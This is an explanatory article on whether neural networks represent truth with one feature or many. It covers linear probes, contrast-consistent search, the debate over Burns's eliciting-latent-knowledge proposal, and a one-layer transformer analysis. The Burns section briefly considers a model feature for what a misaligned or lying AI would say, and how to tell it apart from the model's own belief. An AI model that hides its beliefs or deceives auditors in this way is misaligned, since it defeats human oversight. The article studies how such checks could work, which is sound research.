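# One representation of truth or many in neural networks: the theoretical arguments

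## What it would mean for a network to have one truth feature

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Information about truth helps with this task, even though truth isn't the goal of training. After several correct statements in a reference work, for example, the next statement is probably correct too. Many researchers therefore suspect that capable networks internally compute whether a statement is true, but they disagree about the form this takes. On the single-feature view, a network represents belief with one truth feature that works in every domain, including arithmetic, geography and history. On the separate-features view, it has many features that each behave like a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that should obey the rules of probability), and each works only for one domain, genre or speaker.

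Whether a network has one representation of truth or many affects how far people can trust beliefs read from its internals instead of its output. The answer depends on what "having a truth feature" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least three ways.

### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 entries. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of a statement,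 because it can contain information from the whole statement. The notation a(s) means the activation of a statement s.

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. It never receives the sentence itself. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict truth in 2023. A linear probe for truth has this form:

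p(s) = sigmoid(w·a(s) + b)

Here w is a list of weights, as long as the activation. The product w·a(s) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose activations have two entries, w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activation (1, 0.5) gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.82. A statement with activation (−0.5, 1) gets −1 − 1 = −2, which becomes about 0.12.

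The vector w points in some direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements lie further along that direction than false ones, w is a truth direction. Researchers can find one by fitting w to labelled statements or, more crudely, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. A concept need not lie along a straight line like this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

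The formula above, with one w and one b for every statement, expresses the single-feature view. For the separate-features view, the weights need an index:

p(s) = sigmoid(w_d·a(s) + b_d)

where d is the domain or the speaker. Domains and speakers behave a little differently here. The subject of a statement usually settles its domain, so only one w_d applies. With speakers, several apply at once: for "the Earth is six thousand years old", a feature for what a geologist would accept should be low while a feature for what a young-earth creationist would accept is high.

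Herrmann and Levinstein set a strict requirement, which they call uniformity: the same decoding scheme must work in every domain. They count a direction that flips its sign between subjects as a different scheme. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a flip. Its probes separated simple true and false facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but between layers 4 and 10 they sorted negated facts almost perfectly backwards, with true statements on the false side. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, so whether a network seems to have one truth direction or several can depend on which layer is tested.

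### Decodable, elementary, used

When people say "the network has a truth feature", the weakest thing they mean is that truth is *decodable*, so a probe can use a single vector w to sort true from false statements across domains. A stronger claim is that truth is *elementary*, meaning that the network itself computes one quantity for truth, rather than the probe assembling it from several unrelated ones. A third claim is that the network *uses* the feature, so that its value helps determine the text the network produces.

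Evidence for decodability is fairly good. Probes might respond to wording rather than truth, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests classifiers trained on the words alone. On most of the usual truth datasets, these do little better than chance. In one transfer test, a classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations. On the same test, the activation probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 got 96% and 99% on two sizes of Llama-2. But in the same comparison, probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% on one model and 55% on the other.

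Being able to decode truth from a network's activations is very weak evidence that truth is an elementary feature of the network. Suppose a toy network's activations have two entries. The first holds a score for geography statements and the second a score for arithmetic statements, and the entry not in use is zero. True and false geography statements are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false arithmetic statements are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two features are completely separate, yet a linear probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 classifies all four points correctly. A general truth direction therefore exists in the activation space, but the two scores are added only in the probe, and no part of the network computes whether a statement is true regardless of its topic.

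Bad transfer doesn't prove that a network has separate truth features, either. In the toy network, a probe fitted only to geography would get w = (1, 0) and return exactly 0.5 for every arithmetic statement, as the separate-features view predicts. But a network with a shared truth feature and a stronger signal specific to geography could produce a similar failure, because the probe would rely mainly on the stronger signal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* against earlier work that took failed transfer as proof of separate features. They hold that general, partly shared and domain-specific truth directions coexist.

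To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene. The common method is steering, which means adding some multiple of a direction to the activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer-grained test on a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 smaller features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weights each one and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. The top hundred features on each list had only twelve in common. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for sixteen that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for sixteen random ones.

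This result comes from one model under one kind of prompt, an instruction to answer falsely. The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False", so the removal pushed the model towards one answer rather than making it honest. Still, the overlap of twelve in a hundred makes it hard to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence of what the network uses.

A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B, where earlier researchers had already found a direction that changes the output. If a probe's direction has no effect there, the probe is at fault. Ying and colleagues find that a general truth direction decodes well but doesn't improve the model's answers when they add it. That direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, as they suggest, or they may have missed the direction that affects the answers. Successful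 steering wouldn't show that there is one truth feature either, because in the toy network, adding (1, 1) to an activation raises both the geography score and the arithmetic score, although the two are separate features. A better test would be to move one feature and check whether answers change in both domains.

People who hold the single-feature view assert all three claims. They think one w decodes truth in every domain because the network computes one quantity, which training produced because it helps to predict text. People who hold the separate-features view deny that any general truth feature is elementary, and therefore deny that the network uses one. They can accept that one probe can decode truth, but they expect the network to use narrower features, each where it applies. The main disagreement is therefore over whether a general truth feature is elementary. Probing results provide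 the weakest evidence on that claim, so much of the case for either view has to come from arguments about what training should produce.

### Searching for truth without labels

Fitting a probe ordinarily requires statements already labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need the labels. It relies on a consistency constraint, a logical rule that truth must satisfy: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

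Burns and colleagues start from yes-no questions, such as "Is 22+59=237?". They write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the network's activations for each text. One text is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. A probe that detected only that word would give every pair perfectly opposite values without detecting truth. To remove most of this difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".

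They then look for the w and b that make a loss as small as possible over all the pairs. Write p⁺ for the probe's value on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its value on the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two values sum to one. A probe could achieve this by returning 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, rules that out by penalising the smaller of the two values unless it is near zero.

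Suppose a probe gives the sum above p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8. The values add up to 0.9, so the consistency loss is (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The smaller value is 0.1, so the confidence loss is also 0.01, and the total is 0.02. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ with 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.15, and read this as "No". Other values for the same pair compare as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
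|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. The method can therefore find a direction that separates true from false without showing which end is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false to the two ends gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to determine the right one in principle, using statements joined by "and".

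Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and several of the datasets concern things like whether a film review is positive, so "truth" here means the right answer to a classification task. The result with misleading prompts is probably more interesting. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

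A later replication, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, confirms that a single probe of this kind works across datasets with little drop in accuracy. But random, untrained directions also averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets, partly because one can choose which end means "true". On questions outside the training set, the probe's loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss it would get by answering 0.4 to everything, so a direction can evidently carry information about right answers without behaving much like a credence.

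Even a very low loss wouldn't show that a feature represents truth. A feature for "what most people would say" also gives opposite values to a statement and its negation on ordinary questions, so it counts as truth-like, meaning that it behaves as truth would on the tests applied. How many of a network's features pass the consistency test is a separate and contested question.

### Questions with and without a check

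A resolvable question is one whose answer people can check, now or later, by a procedure they trust. "Is 22+59=237?" is resolvable now by arithmetic. "Will climate change cause a global recession by 2050?" is resolvable later, provided economists agree on what would count as climate change causing a recession.

An unresolvable question is one whose answer we will never have a trusted way to check. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that there is an even number of stars in the Milky Way. The claim is presumably true or false at any given moment, if "star" is defined sharply enough, but nobody will count the stars. They also mention the question of whether humans have free will, where people disagree even about what would settle it.

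The consistency constraint still applies when the answer is unknown. The values for "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" should sum to one even if nobody knows the number. This rules out some features that only resemble truth. For example, a feature for "true and easy to verify online" should be low for both answers, so its values will sum to well below one. But the constraint doesn't rule out a feature for what most people would say about free will, since those answers can be consistent.

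The question matters in practice because trusted labels are scarce. A developer or auditor who wants to know what a network internally treats as true will have labels for some resolvable questions, choose the feature that best fits those labels, and then want to rely on it for questions whose answers can't be checked. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that usable test questions have to be settled and unambiguous, and that on such questions truth coincides with many other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. If the network has one truth feature, the auditor has to distinguish it from these properties only once. If it has a separate feature for each domain, getting w right for arithmetic and geography gives no assurance about the w for free will, where there are no labels to reveal a mistake.

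## Burns's proposal that only a few features behave like truth

In December 2022 Collin Burns, the first author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, argued that a capable language model will have only a few truth-like features. If he is right, researchers could list every feature that obeys the logic of truth and then work out which one is the model's belief, even for questions without labels. This is a loose version of the single-feature view because it allows several truth-like features, including one for what people would say. Each feature still has to apply to questions of every kind, since otherwise the list would be long.

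Burns had in mind a much stronger successor to GPT-3, which he calls GPT-n. Suppose GPT-n learns to predict news articles from their dates well enough to predict future ones. It would then contain information that no person has. Human feedback can't bring this information out, because people can't tell whether the answers are right. A method without labels runs the same way on hard questions as on easy ones, so Burns thought that success on easy questions would be some evidence that the method also works on hard ones.

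### The argument for a short list

Burns starts by observing that networks learn features that help with their task. Image networks learn to detect edges, and language models learn grammar and sentiment. Sentiment helps a model predict text because a review that opens with praise will probably contain more praise later. Burns reasons that truth should help with prediction in the same way.

Useful features also tend to take a simple form, often a direction in activation space. In older systems that represented each word as a list of numbers, starting with the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen". Linear probes also classify photographs accurately from the activations of image networks trained without category labels.

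Finally, truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey. A statement and its negation can't both be false, for example, but a sentiment feature could give low values to both "the funeral is on Monday" and "the funeral isn't on Monday". A search for features that obey these rules should therefore find truth and few other features.

This makes it plausible that a search could find truth in a network. To get from there to the model's own beliefs, Burns needs four hypotheses:

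1. GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It may often help to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so. Whether Bill Gates in particular would think so usually doesn't help, unless the prompt asks about him.
2. Researchers can find all of these features. They could run contrast-consistent search once, run it again for a feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
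3. One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true, as far as GPT-n can tell.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without labels.

Burns measures the remaining difficulty in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of candidate features. He usually imagines 1 to 3 bits remaining, which means two to eight candidates. He thinks even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

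To choose among the remaining candidates, Burns would look for ways they should behave differently. For example, a feature for human opinion should not favor either answer on questions that only GPT-n can answer. A feature for what a misaligned AI would say is harder to exclude, because it could favor one answer as strongly as the feature for the model's own belief does. Burns suggests, only as a sketch, that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies. If so, the disagreements between the two candidates should be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest answers.

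### Would a model represent truths that no person knows?

The third hypothesis is hardest to defend for questions beyond human knowledge. DeepMind's program MuZero plays Go better than any person, but nothing connects its knowledge of the game to sentences. Burns accepts that GPT-n's knowledge could be similarly unconnected to language, but gives two reasons why he doesn't expect this.

Burns first predicts that if a prompt contains very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, together with the correct answers, GPT-n will go on to answer new questions of the same difficulty correctly. He reasons that a good predictor should continue a run of right answers with another right answer.

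The second claim is that GPT-n must then represent truth internally. To continue the prompt, it has to infer that the speaker gives true answers and work out which answer is true. If GPT-n doesn't do this by default, Burns would write prompts that a truthful, superhuman speaker could plausibly have written, so that simulating such a speaker improves the model's predictions. He also thinks it's much easier to get a model to compute whether a statement is true than to get it to say so, and a probe needs only the computation.

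One reader doubted that truth would improve predictions beyond what a model gets from representing the worldview of generally accurate authors. A feature for that worldview would repeat any error those authors share. Burns replied that the reader was probably right by default in many settings, but that truth itself should help in at least some, such as the prompt full of hard questions. But that prompt is unusual, because very little training text contains correct answers that no human author knew. It's therefore unclear how much training would do to build a truth feature.

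Burns put about 75–80% on the hypothesis that GPT-n will represent the truth of such inputs much as current models represent the truth of ordinary inputs. But the hypothesis also counts as true if GPT-n doesn't do this by default and researchers can easily change it so that it does. Most of the probability came from that second possibility, so his confidence that ordinary training is enough must have been much lower.

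In the most important reply to these claims, a critic accepted the prediction about behaviour and agreed that GPT-n will represent truth in some sense, but argued that what matters is how simple that representation is to decode. Suppose an auditor trains a probe on questions with human labels. Both "report the truth" and "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss" fit the labels well, where the loss counts disagreements with the labels, including wrong ones. The two procedures give different answers only where the labellers make mistakes, and training will tend to find whichever is simpler.

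If truth lies along one direction, reporting it takes only a single list of weights w, while predicting the labellers' mistakes takes a much more complicated calculation, so training favours honest reporting with or without labels. But if GPT-n's knowledge about a hard question is spread over many separate calculations, decoding the truth may be no simpler than predicting the labels. The critic found Burns's two claims unconvincing on this point, but still thought the hypothesis more likely than not, at least for models somewhat beyond human level.

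Burns answered that truth in future models should resemble sentiment in current ones, and asked why the two should differ. One difference is that human writing constantly expresses sentiment, so representing it helps a model predict the training text, whereas answers beyond human knowledge are nearly absent from that text. Burns also expects the network to have a feature for human opinion. That feature and the one for truth could both be single directions, equally simple to read, so simplicity doesn't determine which one a probe will find.

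### Counting the labellings that pass

Another reader thought that the first hypothesis was far too optimistic, and that a network could have an enormous number of truth-like features. The argument is easiest to see with a toy network that stores three unrelated statements:

- A: Paris is in France (true).
- B: Rome is in Spain (false).
- C: 7 is a prime number (true).

Suppose each statement has its own direction. The activation for A is (1, 0, 0) and the activation for its negation is (−1, 0, 0). The activations for B and C use the second and third entries in the same way. A probe with w = (5, −5, 5) and b = 0 gives A sigmoid(5), or about 0.993, and its negation about 0.007. These sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is about 0.00004. The probe correctly treats A and C as true and B as false.

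But w = (5, 5, 5) has the same loss, and it labels all three statements as true. Any choice of signs gives this loss, because changing the sign of one entry swaps the values for a statement and its negation. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices, so all eight labellings pass the negation test. With d independent facts, 2^d labellings pass.

The obvious remedy is to add stronger logical rules. If we add a fourth statement, "A and B", with its own direction, sixteen labellings pass the negation test. The rule for "and" requires the new statement to be true exactly when A and B are both true, so each labelling of A, B and C allows only one value for it, and eight of the sixteen remain. The last column of the table shows whether a labelling's mirror image, with every value reversed, also satisfies the rule.

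| A | B | C | "A and B" must be | Does the mirror image pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | true | false | no |
| true | false | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | false | no |
| false | true | false | false | no |
| false | false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | false | false | yes |

The correct labelling is in the third row. Reversing every label makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which breaks the rule for conjunctions. A conjunction with one true part and one false part can therefore be used to distinguish truth from its reverse, which is impossible with negation alone.

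The conjunction rules out half of the sixteen labellings, but all eight labellings of A, B and C remain. Adding more compound statements doesn't change this, because each labelling of the independent facts determines the value of every compound built from them. With d independent facts, 2^d labellings always remain. Logical rules therefore exclude incoherent labellings, but not coherent ones that are false.

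Giving "A and B" its own direction also favours the method. Suppose its activation were instead the average of the activations for A and B, (½, ½, 0). The correct probe, w = (5, −5, 5), would then give it 0.5 instead of a low value. Only labellings that give A and B the same label would pass, and the correct labelling gives them different ones. Burns also worried that, in practice, the open models of the time handled "and" and "or" too badly for a linear probe to be accurate on such statements.

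The reader who raised the counting objection thought a real network might store facts in groups, and didn't expect it to give every fact its own direction. One group might be the facts that Democrats accept and Republicans don't, and another might be everything that follows from climate change being real. Once truth becomes useful late in training, the network could represent it by combining existing groups with the right signs, without a new circuit. Other combinations of signs would pass the negation test too. Ten groups give 1,024 labellings, which is as many as Burns was willing to accept, but with 300 groups it would take 300 bits of information to pick out the true labelling.

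In a network that groups facts, a probe could decode truth across all the groups, but the network's elementary features would be the groups themselves. The objection therefore also supports the separate-features view if the network builds truth this way, but neither side offered evidence on whether it does.

### Why a limit on features doesn't limit directions

One answer to the counting objection is that a network can't learn more distinct features than its weights can specify, so the number of features should grow at most in proportion to the number of weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the number of weights in each layer grows with the square of the width d (the number of entries in an activation). If the best depth grows with the logarithm of the width, the limit is on the order of d² log d. For a width of 4,096, that is roughly 140 million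 features, ignoring constants, while the counting objection allows up to 2^4096 labellings, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

Both calculations can be right, because they count different things. The toy network only has to compute three elementary features, one for each fact. The eight labellings come from the signs that a probe assigns to those features, without any extra computation by the network. Contrast-consistent search looks for directions with a low loss, so a limit on what the network computes doesn't prevent the method from returning a direction whose loss is low by coincidence.

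The number of features that fit in a layer may be much larger than its width. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that neurons can store exponentially many features that linear probes can read, provided only a few are active on any one input. This result covers storage, but training still has to find weights that compute each feature, so the number of weights can also limit the number of features.

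Defending Burns's first hypothesis would require restricting the search to features that are useful for the network to compute. "True according to Alice" could be such a feature, and a list of features like it might be manageable. But a feature that is high when a statement is either true or mentions a banana, but not both, and low otherwise, is an arbitrary combination of two simpler features. A list of every such combination would be unmanageable. Nobody in the exchange proposed a test to distinguish useful features from arbitrary combinations.

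### Twenty directions, or one feature twenty times

The labellings in the toy network are hypothetical, but *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* looked for multiple truth-like directions in real models. The replication ran contrast-consistent search, then ran it again, requiring the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the old one, and continued for twenty rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

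On this evidence, there are at least twenty good candidates for the model's beliefs, and combinations of them are often good candidates too. If each of the twenty can be included or left out, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million, and choosing among them takes 20 bits instead of Burns's 1 to 3.

Burns didn't think these were twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them and sort the statements in roughly the same way. He also pointed to what happened in the same experiments when a single direction, the average activation of true statements minus the average for false ones, was removed from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 50%, even for probes trained with labels. This suggested to Burns that there was functionally one truth-like feature, which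 his method had located imprecisely.

The accuracies mostly support Burns. On a yes-no question, two probes that disagree can't both be right, so probes with error rates of 8% and 9% can disagree on at most 17% of questions. By contrast, a randomly chosen labelling from the counting objection agrees with the truth only half the time. So the twenty directions give largely the same answers, at least on the questions tested. But the agreement that matters for Burns's proposal is on questions without labels, and high accuracy on ordinary datasets can't establish that.

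### When another feature is more prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned the worry about rival features into a theorem. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example according to whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe that returns p⁺ = h on the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h on the "No" text. Its consistency loss is

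[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

One of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero as well. Every rule h therefore has a probe with the best possible loss, even if h has nothing to do with truth.

A second theorem covers probes that return values between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any labelling, one can replace each value p with 1 − p on every question where the probe disagrees with the labelling. The new probe produces the chosen labelling and has the same loss. For the losses to match, Farquhar and colleagues first have to correct a bias towards low values in the original loss. For instance, reversing the pair (0.8, 0.1) gives (0.2, 0.9), which raises the original confidence loss from 0.01 to 0.04, although the new pair is just as confident.

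Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. In the toy network with three facts, a linear probe can express every labelling, but a real layer may allow far fewer. In practice, the result of a search depends on which features stand out most in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what a search finds.

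In one experiment they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. They then ran contrast-consistent search and two ordinary methods for finding structure in data, one that finds the direction of greatest variation and one that sorts the points into two clusters. On the original prompts, all three methods distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two ordinary methods tracked the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its runs, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

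A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion of hers to each prompt. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature the methods found might only record whether Alice's answer matches the proposed answer, rather than what Alice believes, because the prompt used the same vocabulary for both answers.

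Matching words can't explain the result of a third experiment, because Alice never gave her opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she answered incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. The method did relatively well on other topics, and the two ordinary methods mostly gave the correct answer on all topics.

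These results are compatible with Burns's first hypothesis, since he made an exception for people the prompt asks about, and these prompts were all about Alice. But Farquhar and colleagues don't expect the list of truth-like features to be short, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people should also be useful for predicting text from the internet. Such features would also obey any additional logical rules, to the extent that the beliefs they represent are consistent. The experiments don't show how many such features a model has. Probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment, so truth was still decodable, but nothing in the search without labels favored truth over the other features.

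They also found that contrast-consistent search and the direction-of-greatest-variation method agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. In the original results, the greatest-variation method was about 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search, although it does not use logical consistency. This weakens Burns's argument from his own method. If the method succeeded mostly because it compares pairs of texts that differ only in their answer, as it may have, its success is poor evidence that few features obey the logic of truth.

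### Newer methods without labels

The problem has persisted with later models and methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. On a dataset of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly asked whether they were true. Combining several probes avoided this on the political statements but failed on a dataset of online comments, where toxicity was the most prominent feature.

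Two of the methods add to the negation test. One combines the loss from contrast-consistent search with labels for easy questions, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. The other, bootstrapping, has a model label some examples, puts those labels into the prompt for the next round, and repeats. This favours sets of labels that the model can predict from one another, which is a stricter requirement than consistency between a statement and its negation. Neither method was reliable across the tests.

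The most relevant test of Burns's proposal, by Canavan and colleagues, mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the maths, and bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The test didn't include richer logical rules, such as those for "and" or implication. Such rules might not have caught this failure, because a set of liberal answers can be consistent, and the values for any compound statements would follow from those answers.

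## A one-layer transformer that learns a shared truth signal

Logical rules can't single out truth, because many false sets of labels obey them too. Another argument for a single truth feature is that tracking truth could help a network predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, a tendency called truth co-occurrence. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat, so a network that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

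To test the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in which truth has no other use, and worked out how the networks represent truth.

### Four tokens and a hidden variable

Each training text has four tokens: x, y, x′ and y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as France and Japan, and y and y′ are attributes, such as their capitals. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x); for example, g(France) = Paris. For each text, a hidden variable T is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". If T = 0, both are random draws from the set A of all attributes, as in "France Rome Japan Cairo".

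T is not in the network's input, and true and false texts don't differ in style, so the network can infer T only by checking whether y is the right attribute for x. If y is wrong, T must be 0, and if it is right, T is almost certainly 1, because a random draw rarely hits the right attribute. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, the probability that T = 1 given a correct y is 0.998.

Suppose a network has memorised every correct attribute and must predict y′. Its loss in bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. If it ignores T, its best option is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over A. Its loss is then about log₂(1/ρ) when T = 1 and log₂(|A|/(1 − ρ)) when T = 0, where |A| is the number of attributes.

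A network that infers T can do better. When T = 1, it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1 and has no loss. When T = 0, it gives every attribute the same probability and has a loss of log₂|A|. Inferring T therefore saves log₂(1/ρ) bits on a true text and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on a false one. The average saving is

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, a standard measure of how uncertain a yes-no variable is. The formula is exact only for infinitely many attributes, but with 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5 the saving is already 0.99 bits, compared with the formula's 1 bit.

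| ρ | Bits saved on a true text | Bits saved on a false text | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Inferring T is most useful when true and false texts are equally common. When 99% of texts are true, the average benefit is small, and most of it comes from the rare false texts.

### Comparing the stated answer with the stored one

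The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one layer. Its activations have an input entry and an output entry for every token, plus one entry for each position in the text. Input entries record which tokens the network has received, and output entries determine what it predicts. At each position, the network transforms all the tokens so far with a learned matrix W, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's entries. It then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activation to a fixed length.

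After training, W does roughly the following to a subject x and an attribute y:

W(x) = −α₁·in(x) + β₁·out(g(x))

W(y) = α₂·in(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂·out(y)

Here in(·) and out(·) are the input and output entries for a token, g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y, and the four strengths α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive. A subject adds its correct attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. If all four strengths are 1, the contributions of the first two tokens add up as follows:

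| Entry | "France Paris" | "France Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| in(France) | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| in(Italy) | 0 | 1 |
| out(Paris) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| out(Rome) | 0 | −1 |

All the entries in this sum cancel for the true statement, while four remain for the false one. In general, the sum's squared length is smaller for a true statement by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is 4 in this example.

Normalisation turns the difference in length into a truth direction. The activation at y also contains a 1 for the token y and a 1 for its position, and averaging over two tokens halves the four entries in the table. If W's effects on the position entries cancel, the squared length of the activation is 2 for the true statement and 2 + 4 × (½)² = 3 for the false one. Before normalisation, the position entry is 1 in both cases, so it carries no information about truth. Afterwards it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for the true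 statement and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for the false one. A probe could therefore distinguish the statements by checking whether the position entry is above 0.64.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this separation exists for any positive strengths. (The proof leaves out the halving and so overstates the gap, but the separation exists either way.) They also prove that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones before normalisation, when the activation is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. Swapping the attributes of the true statements "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives the false statements "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Both pairs contain the same parts, so a linear probe's scores add up to the same total for each pair. The probe therefore can't put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones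 below it.

This partly answers the objection that a network could have a separate direction for each fact. The one-layer network stores its facts separately, but a mismatch in any of them makes the activation longer, and normalisation converts that length into a single direction. Since the network itself computes this quantity, the truth direction is elementary as well as decodable.

The network also uses the comparison when it predicts y′. After "France Paris Japan", the output entry for Paris cancels out, and Tokyo gets the highest score. After "France Rome Japan", Paris and Tokyo tie. The false statement also makes the activation longer, so normalisation shrinks all the scores and flattens the prediction. The network therefore assigns a higher probability to its stored answer after a true statement than after a false one.

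Truth co-occurrence may not fully explain why W takes this form. In a simplified version of the network, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three training steps of a suitable size, two on predicting y and one on predicting y′, produce roughly the right W even when every training text is true. Inferring T doesn't reduce the loss in that case, because H₂(1) = 0, so the truth direction is a by-product of how normalisation affects training. But this result depends on attention weighting all tokens equally. When they trained the attention as well, still using only true texts, the network learned to ignore the first statement and no truth direction appeared.

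### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer network on data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The network memorised over 99% of the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and it gave them a probability close to 1 even in false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches, or about a million texts. At roughly the same time, the network began giving the memorised attributes a lower probability after false statements.

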